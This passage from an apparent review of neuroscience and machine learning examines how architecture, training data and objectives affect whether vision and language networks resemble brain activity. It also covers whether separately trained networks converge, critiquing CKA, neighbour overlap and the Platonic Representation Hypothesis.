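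Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from random weights to predict brain activity in people looking at photographs, with separate networks for regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies, words and places. They then removed every photograph that contained a person and retrained the face and body networks.

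Both networks still responded most to the missing category. For the face region, Khosla and Wehbe measured how much the part of a picture that activated each unit overlapped with a person's head, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. The median overlap fell from about 0.13 to 0.08, but 1,935 units still counted as head detectors, down from 2,192. Removing photographs of animals as well gave similar results.

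Khosla and Wehbe conclude that these brain regions respond to general visual patterns that are especially common in faces or bodies. The units of the retrained face network responded most strongly to concentric circles. A face region of this kind could respond weakly to a clock and strongly to a face, so a network could learn the region's preference from clocks alone.

The network had never seen a face, but the people whose brain activity it copied had seen faces all their lives. The experiment therefore shows that a face region's responses to other things reveal its preference for faces, not that the region would develop without experience of faces. Khosla and Wehbe did not repeat the test for the word region by removing text.

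### Recycling resembles fine-tuning

In people, reading takes over circuits that years of seeing have already shaped. The closest counterpart in AI is pretraining a network and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a new task. Architecture affects what the network learns in pretraining, and it can determine which units have access to the new task, as in the 2021 reading network. But the new skill also builds on what the network has already learned.

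If the comparison is right, fine-tuning should rely heavily on features the network already has. One test is to keep those features fixed and train only a new output layer. Khosla and Wehbe did this with pictures of 20 people. Features from an object-recognition network identified the right person 78% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing, while features from a network trained on many faces reached 96%. This comparison is rough because the two networks had different training data, but it suggests that existing features can provide much of the accuracy and that specialised training adds to it. Similarly, in the spelling experiment with untrained monkeys, fixed activity was enough to separate most English words from nonsense.

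Agrawal and Dehaene let training change every layer. They measured how differently each network responded to the two letters in a pair. The literate networks distinguished the letters more clearly than the illiterate networks from V4 onwards, but there was no clear difference in the two earlier layers. This suggests that learning to read reused the early detectors for lines and edges and changed how later layers combined their outputs.

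A unit that already responded to curves might have needed only a small change to pass the threshold for word selectivity, so the rise from about four such units to between 40 and 100 does not show how much was new. Accuracy on photographs stayed steady, but the photographs remained in the training data, so this does not show that learning to read did not harm the older skill. Training on new pictures alone can undo what a network learned earlier, as in Park and colleagues' experiment.

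All 35 literate networks also started from weights trained on objects. The experiment can't show how much this earlier training helped, because no comparison network learned the same words from random weights.

Di Bono and Zorzi (2013), in *Deep generative learning of location-invariant visual word recognition*, provide a partial comparison. They trained a network with no experience of objects on 120 three-letter strings in five positions, without labels. A simple classifier could then identify 99% of the strings, regardless of position, from the activity of the network's deepest layer. The network developed no units for pairs of letters, and the first and last letters had a special status, much as in the networks that had first learned objects. This suggests that such a code depends partly on the structure of written words and doesn't require earlier training on objects. But this network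 received its letters already identified, and identifying letters is the step where experience with objects should help most.

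## What makes a network's representations resemble the brain's

The comparisons between networks and brains so far have mostly concerned particular kinds of unit, such as detectors for letters or faces, but researchers also compare whole patterns of activity. They show the same pictures to people and to a network and measure how closely the structure of the two sets of responses matches. This match is called **representational alignment**. Researchers can change the network's architecture, data or objective to see whether alignment improves.

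The brain data usually come from functional MRI, which estimates activity from blood flow in small cubes of tissue called voxels. MEG, which records the brain's magnetic fields, locates activity less precisely but times it to the millisecond.

### Two measures of similarity

One method tries to predict brain activity from network activity. Put the network's responses to *n* pictures in a table *X*, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and the brain's responses in a table *Y*, with one column per voxel. Ridge regression finds the table of weights *W* that minimises

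‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes overfitting to noise less likely. λ sets the size of the penalty. Each voxel's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses to new pictures.

The other method, representational similarity analysis, fits no weights. For each pair of pictures *i* and *j*, it calculates how different the network's two patterns of activity are, usually as

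*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − corr(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The method also lists how much a brain region's responses differ between the pictures in each pair. The score is the rank correlation between this list and the network's, so it is high if the pairs that produce the most similar responses in the brain region also produce the most similar responses in the network.

The two methods can give conflicting results. In the red-square example, the four pictures have colour *c* and shape *s*, each equal to +1 or −1. Suppose a brain region has two voxels with activities *c* and 3*s*, and a network has two units with activities 3*c* and *s*. We can predict both voxels perfectly by dividing the first unit's activity by three and tripling the second's. The table compares the distances between pictures, using straight-line distance because correlations mean little with only two units.

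| The two pictures differ in | Distance in the brain region | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 2 | 6 |
| Shape only | 6 | 2 |
| Both | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Each row describes two of the six possible pairs, and the rank correlation across all six is 0.5. The network has the right features but in the wrong proportions, which lowers its score on the similarity comparison but not on linear prediction.

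Linear prediction also does not penalize a network for features that the brain region lacks. If two quite different networks each have a large and varied set of features, each is likely to have some linear combination of features that predicts a given voxel, so flexible fitting can give the two networks similar scores.

The similarity comparison doesn't show which features produce the distances. If every test picture were a red circle or a blue square, a network that responded only to colour would match a brain region that responded only to shape. Linear prediction would also find a match. The strongest features dominate the distances, and *Representation Biases* points out that networks represent some features more strongly than others because of the features' complexity or how common they are in the data. Neither method tests whether later stages use the activity, so a high score doesn't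 show that the network and the brain share a concept.

### Task performance, training and fitting

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues compared thousands of small convolutional networks with recordings from 168 sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). The networks differed in design, their filters were random, and only a final classifier learned from examples. Networks that supported better classification also predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.55 for designs chosen at random and 0.78 for designs that an automatic search had tuned for classification. No single design setting predicted the match to IT nearly as well as classification performance did.

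Yamins and colleagues then searched for a larger network that recognised objects as well as people do. The network they found predicted 48.5% of the variation in activity at a typical IT site, after allowing for noise, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model given every object's exact category did worse, so IT activity reflects more than category. The result is evidence that architecture matters, but the researchers identified the useful architectures by their performance on a task.

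Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, separated architecture from training more directly. They showed 118 pictures to 15 people and to several versions of one eight-layer network. The version with random weights matched brain activity to some extent. It matched V1, the first visual area of the cortex, better than the version trained to recognise objects did, but matched IT worse.

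In the trained network, later layers tended to match later brain responses (correlation 0.35). In the untrained network, the order was reversed (−0.6). A network with the same architecture, trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels, showed no order. A network trained to recognise scenes showed the same order as the first network. The order therefore seems to depend on learning meaningful categories, though not on learning objects in particular.

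A network can also model visual areas without matching their hierarchical order. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain activity from V1 to V4 and found that the networks learned non-hierarchical representations (*Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*). Matching the order of the brain's areas may therefore be a consequence of training on visual tasks, not a requirement for modeling those areas.

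Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much fitting contributes to a network's match with the brain. They compared nine convolutional architectures, with 8 to 201 layers, to IT activity in 24 people who viewed 62 pictures. They used similarity matrices and also tried reweighting each network's main features, fitting the weights to some of the people and pictures and testing them on others.

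Without training or reweighting, the networks explained an average of 12% of the explainable variation in IT. Training alone or reweighting alone raised this to about 20%, and the two together raised it to 48%. Some of the trained architectures clearly differed from one another before reweighting, but afterwards the differences were no larger than those between individual people. Deeper networks were no better than shallow ones.

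Architectures that matched IT well before training also tended to match it well after training, but the correlation fell from 0.49 to 0.07 when the features were reweighted. This suggests that the choice among these nine designs affected the proportions of the features more than which features the networks learned. But all nine designs stack many layers of small local filters, so the experiment could not test how much that shared structure matters. The measure may also depend on a small part of each network. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports that reducing a network to fewer than ten dimensions that it shares with other networks had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

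### Size, training and images in DINOv3

The nine networks in that comparison had different designs but nearly the same training data. Raugel and colleagues instead varied size, amount of training and type of image within one family, DINOv3, a set of vision transformers from Meta that learn from unlabelled images. They trained eight versions from scratch and used ridge regression to predict functional MRI data from eight people and MEG data from four.

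For the largest version, with 7 billion weights, the average correlation between predicted and actual voxel activity was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards. These averages are low partly because they cover areas well beyond the visual system. The highest correlation for a single voxel was 0.45.

The match with the brain improved quickly at first, reaching half its final value after about 2% of the training. It reached the halfway point early for visual areas such as V1 and V2, and late for areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Across areas, the match tended to get there later the farther the area was from V1, with a correlation of 0.91. It also got there sooner for early MEG responses than for late ones.

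The areas that the network matched last are also those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (correlation 0.88), and they tend to have a thicker cortex and less myelin, the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training may partly mimic the order in which the brain develops. These correlations probably overlap heavily, because early sensory areas differ from the prefrontal cortex in all these ways. The brain data also came only from adults, so the study did not observe brain development.

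Training also made the order of the network's layers match the order of brain areas. After training, early layers best predicted areas near V1 and early MEG responses, while deep layers best predicted areas farther from V1 and later responses. Before training, the order was reversed, as Cichy and colleagues had found in a network with a different architecture and objective.

Size had a smaller effect. Raugel and colleagues compared four versions after equally long training on the same 1.7 billion images:

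| Number of weights | Average correlation with voxel activity |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

Making the network about fifty times larger thus added 0.011, whereas training the 7-billion-weight version added 0.06. The gains from size were mainly in higher areas, including the prefrontal cortex. But the comparison between size and training is uneven, because an experimenter can remove all of a network's training but not all of its architecture. Even the smallest version has 12 transformer layers.

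Three of the eight versions, with 300 million weights each, differed only in whether they trained on everyday photographs, satellite images or images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain, so features that are useful for cells or landscapes also help predict brain responses to ordinary scenes. The version trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, in both V1 and the prefrontal cortex.

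This controlled comparison shows that the data matter. The reason is less clear, because the people in the scanner also looked at everyday photographs. The satellite network may have matched less well because human brains learn from everyday scenes, or because it was worse at processing unfamiliar pictures. Testing both people and networks on satellite images would help distinguish these explanations.

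All eight versions of DINOv3 had the same basic design and learned without labels. The experiment therefore shows how size, training and images affect DINOv3's resemblance to the brain, but not whether a different kind of network or objective would give similar results.

### Training on eight broad categories

In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) varied the objective to find out how few classes could replace the usual 1,000 and still produce the same similarity to the brain.

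They made broad classes from the activity of a network that somebody else had already trained:

1. They recorded its responses to all the training photographs and found the main directions in which these responses varied.
2. They split the photographs into two halves along the first direction, then split them again along the second, and so on. Three splits gave 2³ = 8 classes.
3. They trained new networks from scratch to predict these classes, keeping the architecture, photographs and training settings the same.

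The new networks, when trained on as few as eight classes, matched the inferior temporal cortex in monkeys and the high-level visual areas in people at least as closely as a network trained on 1,000 classes did. The main tests used a simple convolutional network and compared its representations with the brain's using similarity matrices. The results were similar with linear prediction, with two larger convolutional designs, and with a vision transformer.

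The content of the categories mattered much more than their number. When Mehta and Bonner made the categories from raw pixel values, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the trained networks matched high-level brain areas less well than an untrained network did.

Because the eight automatically derived classes may have inherited their structure from a network that had already learned fine distinctions, Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on the handmade classes matched high-level visual areas as well as the 1,000-class network did, though slightly less well than networks trained on the automatically derived classes.

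Networks trained on broad classes had a larger advantage in predicting people's judgements of similarity. Mehta and Bonner used 4.7 million answers from about 12,000 people, who had picked the odd one out of three pictures. A network trained on eight classes matched these answers better than the 1,000-class network did for 82% of objects. It also matched them better overall than every large pretrained model they tested, including DINOv3. Networks trained on only 10,000 photographs with broad labels still did better than the 1,000-class network trained on the whole dataset of about a million.

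People group objects into broad domains such as animals, food and vehicles, and training a network on broad classes separates these groups in its representations. But people can also tell a spaniel from a terrier, which Mehta and Bonner acknowledge requires further learning. A network can therefore match human similarity judgements well without having all the concepts people use.

### Do untrained networks match V1 better?

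Cichy and colleagues, among others, found that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one. If that is right, the architecture alone provides much of the brain's early visual representation, and training damages it. A series of 2026 papers shows how much this conclusion can depend on the analysis.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, trained a small convolutional network on pictures 32 pixels wide and compared it with V1 activity from three people who had viewed 720 pictures. The similarity score was 0.053 for untrained networks and 0.022 for networks trained with backpropagation, the standard method of calculating weight changes. However, the test pictures were 224 pixels wide, seven times the width of the training pictures.

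Leutenegger tested the networks at several resolutions in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026). The untrained networks had no lead at 32 pixels and led by 0.030 at 224 pixels. This suggested that the lead came from a mismatch between the training and test resolutions. But two larger networks trained on 224-pixel pictures also matched V1 best at low resolution, which a simple mismatch could not explain.

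*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), also by Leutenegger, traced most of the lead to how the analysis treats average activity. Some voxels respond strongly to almost every picture, so all the brain's patterns share a profile. If the analysis leaves this profile in, two pictures that produce strong responses count as similar, whatever they show. In V1, response strength depends largely on the picture's contrast.

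The untrained network's similarity matrix also depended heavily on response strength, more so than the trained network's. This raised its score even though both networks predicted the strength of V1's responses equally well. Subtracting each voxel's average over the scanning session cut the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. When Leutenegger instead standardised each network unit, the trained network led by about 0.01 at both 32 and 224 pixels, so the effect of resolution almost disappeared too.

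A second dataset, with eight people, supported this explanation. With the standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. Leutenegger predicted that leaving the common profile in would restore the untrained network's lead, and it did in all eight people. Removing the effect of response strength then eliminated that lead. Under linear prediction, the trained network was ahead in both datasets.

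The results from the first dataset remain less clear. Of 28 distinct analyses, five favoured the untrained network, nine favoured the trained one and 14 showed no clear difference. The untrained network still scored higher when the analysis used straight-line distances. In both datasets, a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks did, so none of them was a good model of V1.

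The correction also affects a related study of learning rules. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), Leutenegger reported that training reduced similarity to V1, and that backpropagation reduced it much more than two rules that change weights using local information, as the brain might. Neither finding is secure:

- A software error had caused the networks trained with the two local rules to process test pictures differently from the others. After Leutenegger fixed it, one local rule reduced the similarity more than backpropagation did.
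- With standardised units, the network trained with backpropagation ended up slightly more similar to V1 than the untrained network. The apparent damage from training therefore also depends on the analysis.

Training did help in the lateral occipital complex, a higher area that responds to objects. The trained network led by only 0.011 there, but it still led by 0.007 with standardised units. In six larger networks, this lead did not hold in all of Leutenegger's analyses.

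### Early and high-level visual areas

Architecture accounts for more of the match in early visual areas than in high-level ones. Mehta and Bonner found that trained and untrained networks differed only slightly in how well they matched people's early visual areas. In monkeys' V1, the untrained network had the highest score. The V1 result comes from correlation-based similarity matrices, so it may have the same problem as the earlier results.

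A good match to V1 is also fairly easy to achieve. Small local filters preserve much of the information about brightness and contrast even when their weights are random, and V1 responds strongly to contrast. An untrained network can therefore resemble V1 without having any human concepts. The comparison of everyday, satellite and cell images showed that training still has some effect on the match.

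In high-level areas, training and what the network learns to distinguish matter more. For example, *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* compared a network pretrained on photographs with versions fine-tuned to be biased towards either animals or objects. In the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, the similarity score was 0.18 for the animal version, 0.11 for the object version and 0.08 for the original. Further back, the animal and object versions did not differ significantly.

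The training objective also affects how a network's layers correspond to brain areas. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the layer that best predicted V1 in most networks, matching the order of these areas in the brain. In an untrained network with the same architecture, the same layer best predicted both areas. This was also true of networks trained on some tasks that did not require the ordering, such as finding edges or solving jigsaws.

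A change in architecture can sometimes have the same effect as a change in training data. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes networks that learned from short videos. Each stage of the network best predicted its corresponding brain area when the size of the visible region and the length of the videos suited that stage. A single network trained on full-size videos came close to the best results for all three areas after its designers changed how each stage pooled information. The new pooling adjusted the difficulty of the task at each stage, which otherwise required different training videos.

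Differences between successful architectures seem to matter less in high-level brain areas. Broad categories worked in both convolutional networks and transformers, and the nine convolutional designs became hard to tell apart after training and reweighting. But the thousands of designs that Yamins and colleagues tested differed greatly, so this holds only among architectures that already learn well, and engineers have discarded most of the others.

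### Language areas

Researchers have similarly compared language models with the brain areas that process language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 functional MRI studies from 2023 to 2025, 22 of which used linear prediction. In a typical experiment, people read or listen to stories while a scanner records their brain activity, and the researchers predict that activity from a model's responses to the same text.

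Larger models usually predict the brain better. Antonello and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size improved accuracy by roughly the same amount. They also found that models predicted the brain better when they were trained on more data or performed better on language tasks. However, a larger model also has more units in each layer, which gives the linear map more features to use as predictors.

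Lin and colleagues tested whether this explained why larger models did better. They compared each trained transformer with an untrained one with the same architecture and number of units, and measured only how much better the trained model predicted brain activity. After this correction, larger models did no better, and training may even have contributed less as size increased.

An untrained transformer can help predict brain activity because its responses still depend on which words it receives and in what order. A large trained model may therefore predict brain activity well partly because its many units can carry simple information about the text, which doesn't require understanding it.

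López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence overall supports the idea that larger and more capable models are more similar to the brain. Lin and colleagues' result makes this doubtful for size itself. There is better evidence that training contributes to the similarity. Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties accounted for part of the match, and Merlin and Toneva found that some of the match in language areas remained after they controlled for information about individual words and for how well the model predicted the next word.

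A language model may need only a modest amount of text to resemble the brain. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might encounter, were almost as similar to the brain as models trained on billions. Further training improved their predictions of text but not of brain activity. Similarly, in the broad-category experiments on vision, learning finer distinctions did not necessarily make a network more like the brain.

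Changing the objective after pretraining has had mixed effects on how closely models resemble the brain. Aw and colleagues reported that training models to follow instructions improved their similarity to the brain by an average of 6%, and Lei and colleagues also found an improvement. But Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they compared models of the same size. Aw and Toneva improved the similarity by training models to summarise stories, although this did not make the models better at predicting text.

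Meek and colleagues fine-tuned language models either on examples of moral reasoning or on brain scans from people making moral judgements. Neither method consistently improved the models' similarity to the brain or their performance on the task. Even a close match to the brain would not have shown what the models valued.

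## Whether different networks converge on the same concepts

**Convergence** is the tendency of separately trained networks to form similar representations. In the comparisons with brains, architectures that learned well often converged. If convergence is strong enough, a network's concepts may depend mainly on the world it learns about and hardly at all on its architecture.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

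In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks with different architectures, objectives and kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, pictures and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a large enough network with enough data recovers the reality that produces them.

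Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on many visual tasks resembled one another more than the ones that did badly. They then gave photographs from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the photographs.

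They suggest three causes:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to separate red circles from blue squares can represent either colour or shape, but if it must also separate red circles from red squares, it needs shape.
- If one representation is best, larger networks are more likely to be able to compute it.
- Among the representations that still fit, a simplicity bias leads networks to the same simple ones.

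Teney and colleagues found that networks' bias toward simple functions depends on architectural components such as ReLU. Networks may therefore converge on the same concepts partly because engineers build them from similar components.

Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised learner. It represents events so that the similarity of two patterns of activity, measured by their dot product, reflects how much more often the events occur together than chance would predict:

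⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + constant

If beaches and boats each appear in 10% of scenes and both appear in 4%, they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, which gives a similarity of log 4. If we also assume that every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, then pictures and sentences have the same statistics, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that sees only sentences arrive at the same similarities. Using real photographs, Huh and colleagues calculated similarities between colours from how often they occur together. The result roughly matched both the arrangement learned from text and the one in human perception.

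Most pictures and sentences do not correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues offer the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a counterexample to their own convergence hypothesis, because it is hard to convey in a picture. They accept that networks with different information cannot converge completely, and they limit the hypothesis to systems that are good at many tasks.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality is not a representation, so representations could not converge to it. The formula above partly answers this objection by specifying a set of similarities that a representation can match, but it does so only for one family of learners.

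### Neighbour overlap and CKA

Most of the evidence depends on two scores. For neighbour overlap, researchers list the *k* inputs that each network represents as most similar to a given input, and count how many appear on both lists. The score is the average share in common:

overlap = (1/*nk*) Σᵢ |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)|

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two lists for input *i*.

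Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. Researchers subtract each unit's average activity and calculate the dot product for every pair of inputs, which gives a table *K* for one network and *L* for the other. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / √(⟨*K*, *K*⟩⟨*L*, *L*⟩)

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Both scores equal 1 for identical representations.

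Consider two networks with one unit each, and the unit's activity for six pictures:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second network | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 1. But the first network places vehicles between animals and flowers, while the second places flowers in the middle, and CKA is only 0.25. Two networks can therefore group the same things together but arrange the groups differently.

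Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, with *k* = 10 and 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01, and a perfect match would score 1. The best match between a language model and a vision model scored 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

### Shared dimensions in 162 vision models

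These scores show how much two networks agree, but not what they agree on. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, broke the representations of 162 vision models into parts and scored how often each part recurred. The models included 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (a design with neither convolution nor attention) and three hybrids. The method had four steps:

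1. They showed every model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. From the activity in the layer before the output, they calculated a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of photographs.
2. They approximated each model's table of similarities *S* by *WW*ᵀ, where *W* has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which gives every photograph a weight. One dimension might give high weights to animals, for example. The 162 models had 8,100 dimensions in all.
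3. For each pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible. They measured agreement by the squared cosine. If one dimension gives a dog, a cat and a car the weights (1, 1, 0) and another gives them (1, 0.5, 0), the agreement is 0.9.
4. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its match in the other 161 models, corrected for the agreement that remains when the photographs are in random order.

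Universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54. The practical maximum was about 0.84, the typical agreement between repeated runs for a single model. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions of their own.

People then labelled 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no clear meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. They described 80% of the most universal dimensions as at least partly semantic, representing categories such as food or animals. Dimensions that reflected only visual properties, such as colour or texture, were about equally common among the most and least universal.

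Models with more universal dimensions were also better at predicting activity in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (correlation 0.74) and matching people's judgements of similarity (0.76). When people picked the odd one out of three pictures, the more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted their choice 42% of the time and the less universal half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

Removing a shared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing an idiosyncratic one, so the shared dimensions were not the largest part of what the models represented. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* reports an even smaller shared portion. It scores over 200,000 dimensions by how well the activity of other networks predicts them, where 1 is perfect prediction. Most scored near zero, even among 20 copies of one small convolutional network that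 differed only in their starting weights. The pattern was much the same across 19 architectures and across nine training tasks.

In each of these comparisons, the few dimensions that all the networks shared were the most similar to activity in the human visual cortex. Few dimensions found in only some architectures resembled brain activity. Part of this pattern arises because shared dimensions tend to account for more of a network's activity. Controlling for this reduced the correlation between universality and similarity to the brain from 0.65 to 0.40 in the comparison of architectures. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions because they processed the same pictures, but these dimensions were much less similar to brain activity.

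### What a non-significant effect of architecture means

Mahner and colleagues also averaged universality over each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one factor. In the table, ω² is the estimated share of the variation between models that the factor explains. The *p*-values are corrected for five comparisons.

| What differed | Models compared | Estimated effect | *p* |
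|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models trained on the same 1,000-class task | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Visual task | 23 ResNet-50s | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other label-free objective | 10 ResNet-50s | 1.76 standard deviations | 0.065 |
| Learning from pictures, from pictures with text, or both | 9 vision transformers | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Standard or larger set of labelled photographs | 12 models in matched pairs of families | 0.18 standard deviations | above 0.99 |

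The visual task a network was trained on had by far the clearest effect on how universal its dimensions were. Networks trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise from pictures had the least universal. But Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality, and that it emerges across many designs.

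The result for architecture is too imprecise to show that architecture is irrelevant. The 95% confidence interval for ω² runs from −0.02 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to one that explains more than a quarter of the variation. The uncorrected *p*-value for architecture is about 0.07, close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but the correction multiplies it by five. The comparison of learning from pictures and text was also non-significant, despite an estimated effect of 0.38, so a non-significant result in such a small sample can be weak evidence that there is no effect.

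The tasks ranged from cleaning up noisy pictures to recognising objects, while the architectures, as in the comparisons with brains, were only ones that already learned well. The larger estimate for visual task therefore does not mean that tasks matter nine times as much as architecture.

Average universality can also miss an effect of architecture altogether. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of convolutional networks and transformers, and agreement is 0.4 between two networks of the same kind and 0.2 between two of different kinds. Every network then averages about 0.3, so both groups have the same universality even though sharing an architecture doubles agreement. The groups in the real sample were unequal, so some of this effect would have shown up in the averages. A direct test would compare agreement within each kind of architecture with agreement between kinds.

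### Does similarity grow with capability?

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that networks will become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of the apparent trend comes from how similarity is measured. With a fixed number of inputs, the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with the number of units. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while two with 48 have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

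To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the photographs, and recalculated the best score many times. They took the level τ that only about 5% of these chance scores exceeded, and converted the real score *s* to

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

or to zero if *s* was below τ. Before the correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86. Afterwards it was 0.45. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are neighbours and not on the overall arrangement, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

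Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can itself remove a trend. For CKA, τ is higher when a layer's activity varies in more directions, as it often does in larger models. If a small model scores 0.30 with τ = 0.10 and a large one scores 0.40 with τ = 0.25, the corrected scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the order reverses. Shi and colleagues found such changes in three of four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

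| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Comparing the middle or last layers, instead of searching for the best pair of layers, left the direction of the corrected trend unchanged in all four families. Convergence in the overall arrangement is therefore possible but not established. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, normalising the activity differently turned strong positive trends into strong negative ones, for both neighbour overlap and CKA.

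*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) offers a third account, in which networks agree on the relations between inputs but not on the distances. For each model, the researchers joined all the inputs into one tree with the shortest total length, and found that more capable models shared more links. The trend weakened when they also required the lengths of the links to match. They see the shared tree as evidence of convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to what neighbour overlap already shows.

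The agreement between vision and language models may also be coarse. In a collection of 1,024 photographs, two models may share a nearest neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million pictures and captions. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car.

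A larger collection with the same *k* tests finer distinctions, which Shi and colleagues say explains at least part of the fall in overlap. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stayed stable when *k* grew with the collection, so both groups' results fit the idea that the networks share broad categories. Longer captions improved the match only up to 100 to 250 words. Recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests did not match vision models more closely, contrary to what the original trend predicted.

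In Shi and colleagues' own measurements, networks with more in common agreed more on fine distinctions. When the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 pictures, the overlap between language and vision models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It fell more slowly between different vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Those copies had the same architecture, data and objective, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three keeps their fine distinctions alike.

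### Untrained language models can look more alike

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that 14 language models were less similar to one another after training than with random weights, the opposite of what we would expect if learning about the world makes networks converge. Their average CKA, a measure of how similar two networks' representations are, was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes the models more different.

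Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, found an even larger gap in CKA but the opposite result for neighbour overlap. In the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, CKA was about 0.8 with random weights and below 0.02 after training, while neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few units with extremely large activity in trained models, which dominate the dot products. These units affect neighbour overlap much less because it depends only on rank order.

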